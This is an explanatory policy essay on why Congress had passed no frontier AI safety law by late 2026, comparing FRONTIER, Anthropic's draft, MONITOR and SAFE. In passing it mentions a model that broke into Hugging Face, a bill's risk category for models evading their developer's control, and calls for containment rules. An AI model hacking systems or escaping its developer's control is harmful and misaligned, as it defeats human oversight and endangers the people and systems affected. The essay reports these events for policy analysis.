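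### From the first hearings to the summer of 2026

Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent body to license the most powerful models. In the fall, the Senate's leaders held nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, but the forums led to no major law.

President Biden moved faster, issuing an executive order on October 30, 2023, that required companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that the Pentagon later threatened to use against Anthropic. But a president can withdraw an executive order, and President Trump withdrew this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

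Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. One bill from those years would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

The exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. It addresses misuse, but it places duties on the person who publishes the image and on the platform, not on the developer whose model made it.

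A major fight in 2025 was over whether to block state AI laws. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on July 1. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The defense bill that Congress passed in December dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but it did not restrict state AI laws. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

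The administration's mood changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to disclose safety information and hire outside auditors. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

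The override of state laws would have gone further than the new federal duties. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, and development meant anything a developer did before deployment. A state could probably still have required a company to check a deployed chatbot for fraud, but it might not have been able to require the company to train the chatbot to refuse fraudulent requests.

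The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, as DLA Piper notes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

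Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a shorter proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which had 74 pages instead of 269. House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by September 17. FRONTIER doesn't seem to have been one of the eleven. In late August, one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still asking for a committee session on it. After the Hugging Face breach, he also wanted the bill to include rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

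By then more members wanted a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a similar appeal in the House on September 16. Two weeks later the developers signed the White House accord, which didn't need a vote in Congress.

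### What the July version of FRONTIER would have done

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in such spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the department, to judge continuously whether its precautions were adequate.

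The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. To renew a final order, the secretary would need a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing and later go to court. Each day it disobeyed an order could cost it $10 million.

The bill also tries to restrain the government. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. If FRONTIER had been law in June 2026, officials who wanted to restrict Anthropic's models on that ground would have had to put their reasons in writing and let the order expire unless they could justify it again. They could still have tried to get around the bill by giving a different reason.

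In return for the federal rules, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

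FRONTIER covers misuse only on a huge scale, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's law. Within those limits it is somewhat broader than California's law, because it counts help with a "cyber weapon" even when a human hacker directs the attack. It also counts theft by deception, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Ray's letter would not count, because $40,000 is below the damage threshold and the model did not act without human oversight. Trahan's summary lists no duty to monitor users, so a developer could comply with the bill without having a fraud classifier.

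### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company called the bill's provisions "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale as in FRONTIER. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check each developer and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

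In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that these evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. He quotes Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". Anthropic's draft lacks FRONTIER's main defense against this, a regulator that can revoke an evaluator's license for passing unsafe models.

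The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm from not stopping the model. The draft would override state frontier AI laws. Unlike FRONTIER, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

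Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. The Pentagon had tried to cut it off from its customers in February, and in June the administration forced it to withdraw two models. But FRONTIER deals better with the danger of government overreach, by letting officials act at once and then making their orders expire. In an emergency, the harm could occur before a court finished hearing a detailed argument.

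Hashim acknowledges that Anthropic's draft improves on FRONTIER in places, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The bills of November and December

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues compared the three proposals and found that none would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

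| | Who evaluates the models | Who can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Private evaluators with a federal license | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Mostly blocked for frontier AI |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Mostly blocked for frontier AI |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organizations | The federal government | Still allowed |
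| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | The federal government, which must approve each release | Still allowed |
| SAFE, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Still allowed |

MONITOR's licensing system is close to what Altman asked for in 2023 and to what the administration already does without a law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

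The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE, the strongest, would require the models it covers to meet standards set by the government and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs).

SAFE would also start slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, which would be quick, most of its provisions would begin in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. The July version of FRONTIER gave the department 180 days to write its main rules and companies a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors.

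None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe would require a company to monitor its users. Government evaluators who test whether a model will help with a nerve agent might well ask how the developer would notice a user who wanted one, but they would have no obvious reason to ask about misuse involving invoices. Passing any of these bills would leave developers making the same choices about most misuse as they do now.

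### State laws and the president

The dispute over preemption explains the inaction of 2025 and much of 2026 well. Most senators refused to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. The June draft offered one, but it still lost many Democrats because it overrode state laws. It also lost votes over its regulations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Democrats criticized the override, while Republicans said the regulations could hurt innovation.

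The later history of FRONTIER suggests the same thing. Obernolte sponsored the July bill, which had support from both parties. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may have other reasons for not joining. But he and his cosponsors had presented the July bill partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the revised bill drops that goal.

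Not all Republicans want to override the states. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican backing SAFE, praises it for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". A bill that let states set their own rules could therefore win over some Republicans, but it isn't clear how many.

Preemption does little to explain 2023 and 2024, when few states had anything to override. California didn't enact its frontier law until September 2025.

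Presidential opposition does not fully explain the delay either, because Congress sent Biden no AI safety law even though he wanted safeguards. Opposition matters more after January 2025, when Trump removed the only federal reporting rule for frontier models and gave Republicans in Congress a reason not to write another. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes how his June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity relied on companies' cooperation even for a clearinghouse for security flaws.

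Trump hasn't vetoed an AI safety bill, because none has reached him. He signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which his wife had campaigned for. His opposition to AI safety bills probably makes Republican leaders reluctant to schedule a vote that would put their party at odds with him.

Few members of Congress thought the matter was urgent, which fits the first two years better than the usual explanations do. Any law needed real effort from both a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, and Biden's order made it easier to wait. AI had not yet done anything that voters were likely to blame Congress for. The drafts became much more serious after Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was also meant to help victims everyone could understand, including teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude images of them.

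### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light national rules over separate state ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

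Campaign money can't have caused the early delay, because the largest groups formed more than two years after the first hearings. Ordinary lobbying began earlier but didn't always work. Several of the largest technology companies wanted the ten-year block on state laws, and they lost 99 to 1.

Lobbying can still have an effect despite that defeat. Passing a law takes majorities in both chambers and a president's signature, but a company that opposes a bill only needs one committee chair to put other business first. Harris's story of lobbyists changing "shall" to "may" also describes influence that doesn't show up in voting records. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the eleven committee bills didn't reach the House floor because companies objected, leaders were busy or the votes weren't there.

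Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have also funded opposing groups, although both companies say they want federal rules. Companies that each sincerely support a law can still delay one by supporting different versions. Lobbying has probably weakened the drafts and lengthened the delay since 2025, but the record doesn't show that it was the main cause of the delay.

### China and the Constitution

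Opponents of regulation often warn that it would help China overtake the United States. This warning can't easily explain why Congress did nothing in 2023 but wrote serious bills in 2026, because it was equally common in both years. The warning also hasn't always prevented action. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's models because officials feared that foreign adversaries would use them.

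China also regulates its own AI companies. Since August 2023, it has required providers of public chatbots that can influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules mainly serve censorship and are a poor model for the United States, but they weaken the claim that any regulation would make the United States lose the AI race. The stronger argument is that an 18-month review of every model would slow American developers, and users could switch to an open-weight Chinese model in the meantime. That is a reason to keep reviews short, and FRONTIER's 45-day limit on provisional orders suggests that its sponsors recognized this.

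The Constitution has affected what Congress proposes more than when it acts. Dictating which lawful things a chatbot may say risks violating the First Amendment, and ordering companies to search conversations for the police risks violating the Fourth. These limits help explain why the frontier AI bills focus on testing and catastrophes and do not regulate users' conversations.

Free-speech concerns don't explain the delay. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon raises far fewer speech problems than the one AI law Congress has passed, which restricts speech directly by making it a crime to publish certain images. Civil-liberties groups warned that the law's 48-hour removal deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful images too, but the House still passed it by 409 votes to 2.

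### Expertise and the speed of the technology

Few members of Congress have technical training. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, is an exception. In 1995 Congress also stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which explained new technologies to members. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he has spent four years learning about AI and isn't sure all his colleagues have.

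The executive branch is short of people too. CAISI has $15 million a year, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too little to assess models systematically. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)).

However, Congress sets that budget, so thin expertise is partly a result of the delay. Congress could have started paying for a capable regulator in 2023. The July bill also did little to establish one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for saying almost nothing about the body that would write its rules and license its evaluators. The bill creates the new under secretary in one line of its definitions.

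Supporters of flexible rules also say that AI changes too fast for legislation. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private evaluators, says it "moves faster than any law can keep up with" (Capitol Releases). There is some evidence for this. Subramanyam wanted to change FRONTIER a month after its introduction because a model had broken into Hugging Face, and by November Trahan had rewritten it.

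But those changes took months, which doesn't explain a delay of years. The central definition has hardly changed. Biden's 2023 order, California's 2025 law and the July FRONTIER bill all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The idea of a federal office that examines frontier models is just as old, and another bill in Congress in 2025 would have had officials test advanced systems and then recommend licensing rules. Lawmakers were able to write a workable bill in 2023 but couldn't agree to pass it.

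Fast progress is a better argument for letting a regulator update the rules, which FRONTIER would allow only in part. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

### The case for waiting

Some people think Congress was right to wait. Lawmakers writing a law in 2023 would have had chatbots in mind, because companies had not yet started giving AI agents access to email, websites and payment systems. Section 230 shows how long an early choice can last. If Congress had moved faster in 2025, it might also have blocked state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules.

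Existing US law already applied to some AI misuse. Fraud and hacking were crimes, the FTC could pursue deceptive companies, and injured people could sue. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), proposes to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI, to require transparency, and to hold off state rules during a three-year "learning period". States such as California wrote laws on frontier AI whose definitions the federal drafts then borrowed, so Congress could learn from the states with no downside to itself.

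The two parts of this argument conflict. Ball trusts the courts and wants to keep the states from adding their own precautionary rules, but relying on the states to fill the gap means letting them add those rules. Congress left both the courts and the states free to act, but Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws.

Supporters of waiting have a stronger case on ordinary misuse than they may realize. If FRONTIER had been in force since 2024, it would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker or required anyone to check Ray's letter. It would also have prevented few of the frauds that the FBI counted in 2025, because it was written to address catastrophes.

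Still, waiting caused two problems that an early law could have avoided. The first is that, without a law, executive branch officials were informally deciding by summer 2026 which models companies could release. A company could satisfy every state law and still not know whether federal officials would let it release a model. Only Congress can replace this informal process with a fair procedure, since a state can't limit what federal officials do.

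The second harm from waiting is that Congress still lacks evidence about misuse. Waiting makes sense if someone learns something in the meantime, which is why Ball's draft paired its learning period with transparency. Congress waited without asking developers for any figures on misuse. If in 2023 it had required the largest developers to publish how many conversations they flagged, how many flags their reviewers dismissed and how many users they reported, it would now have about three years of evidence. That law would not have needed licensing, a new agency or agreement about superintelligence.

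### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Campaign money could still make members of either party wary of voting for AI rules, since Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed that in the midterms.

Every bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January will expire, including FRONTIER, MONITOR and the eleven that cleared House committees. Sponsors can reintroduce them the same week, but the committees will have to start again. The new chairs will decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, which matters a great deal if Republican leaders' reluctance kept the bills off the floor.

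The president and the Senate's rules stay the same. A bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Democrats can't reach those numbers without Republicans, and the Republicans most interested in a federal law have usually wanted limits on state laws in exchange. The dispute over preemption therefore becomes more important after the election, although Democrats can now bargain from a stronger position.

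One possible compromise is a narrow override like the one in July, limited to catastrophic risks, with federal duties at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. For misuse, it would matter most whether states could still make developers act against fraud and threats of ordinary violence. The July text leaves some doubt about this because it protected state rules for deployers and users only if those rules placed no substantive duties on developers over a model's "development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer could argue that better fraud refusals require new training.

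Trump may not veto such a bill. His administration already controls some releases and has told developers to hire auditors by December 31, so he might object less to new rules for companies than to a clause limiting his own power to stop a model. Members of Congress who want both could find the clause harder to get.

Starting in January, the new majority can also use House and Senate committees to demand documents and call executives to testify under oath, neither of which requires the president's signature. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas, though the first ones may go to Nvidia, whose chief executive both parties questioned in December about chips diverted to China. Without seeing any user's messages, a committee could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how many conversations they flag for possible fraud or violence, how many people review those flags and how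 long flags wait for review.
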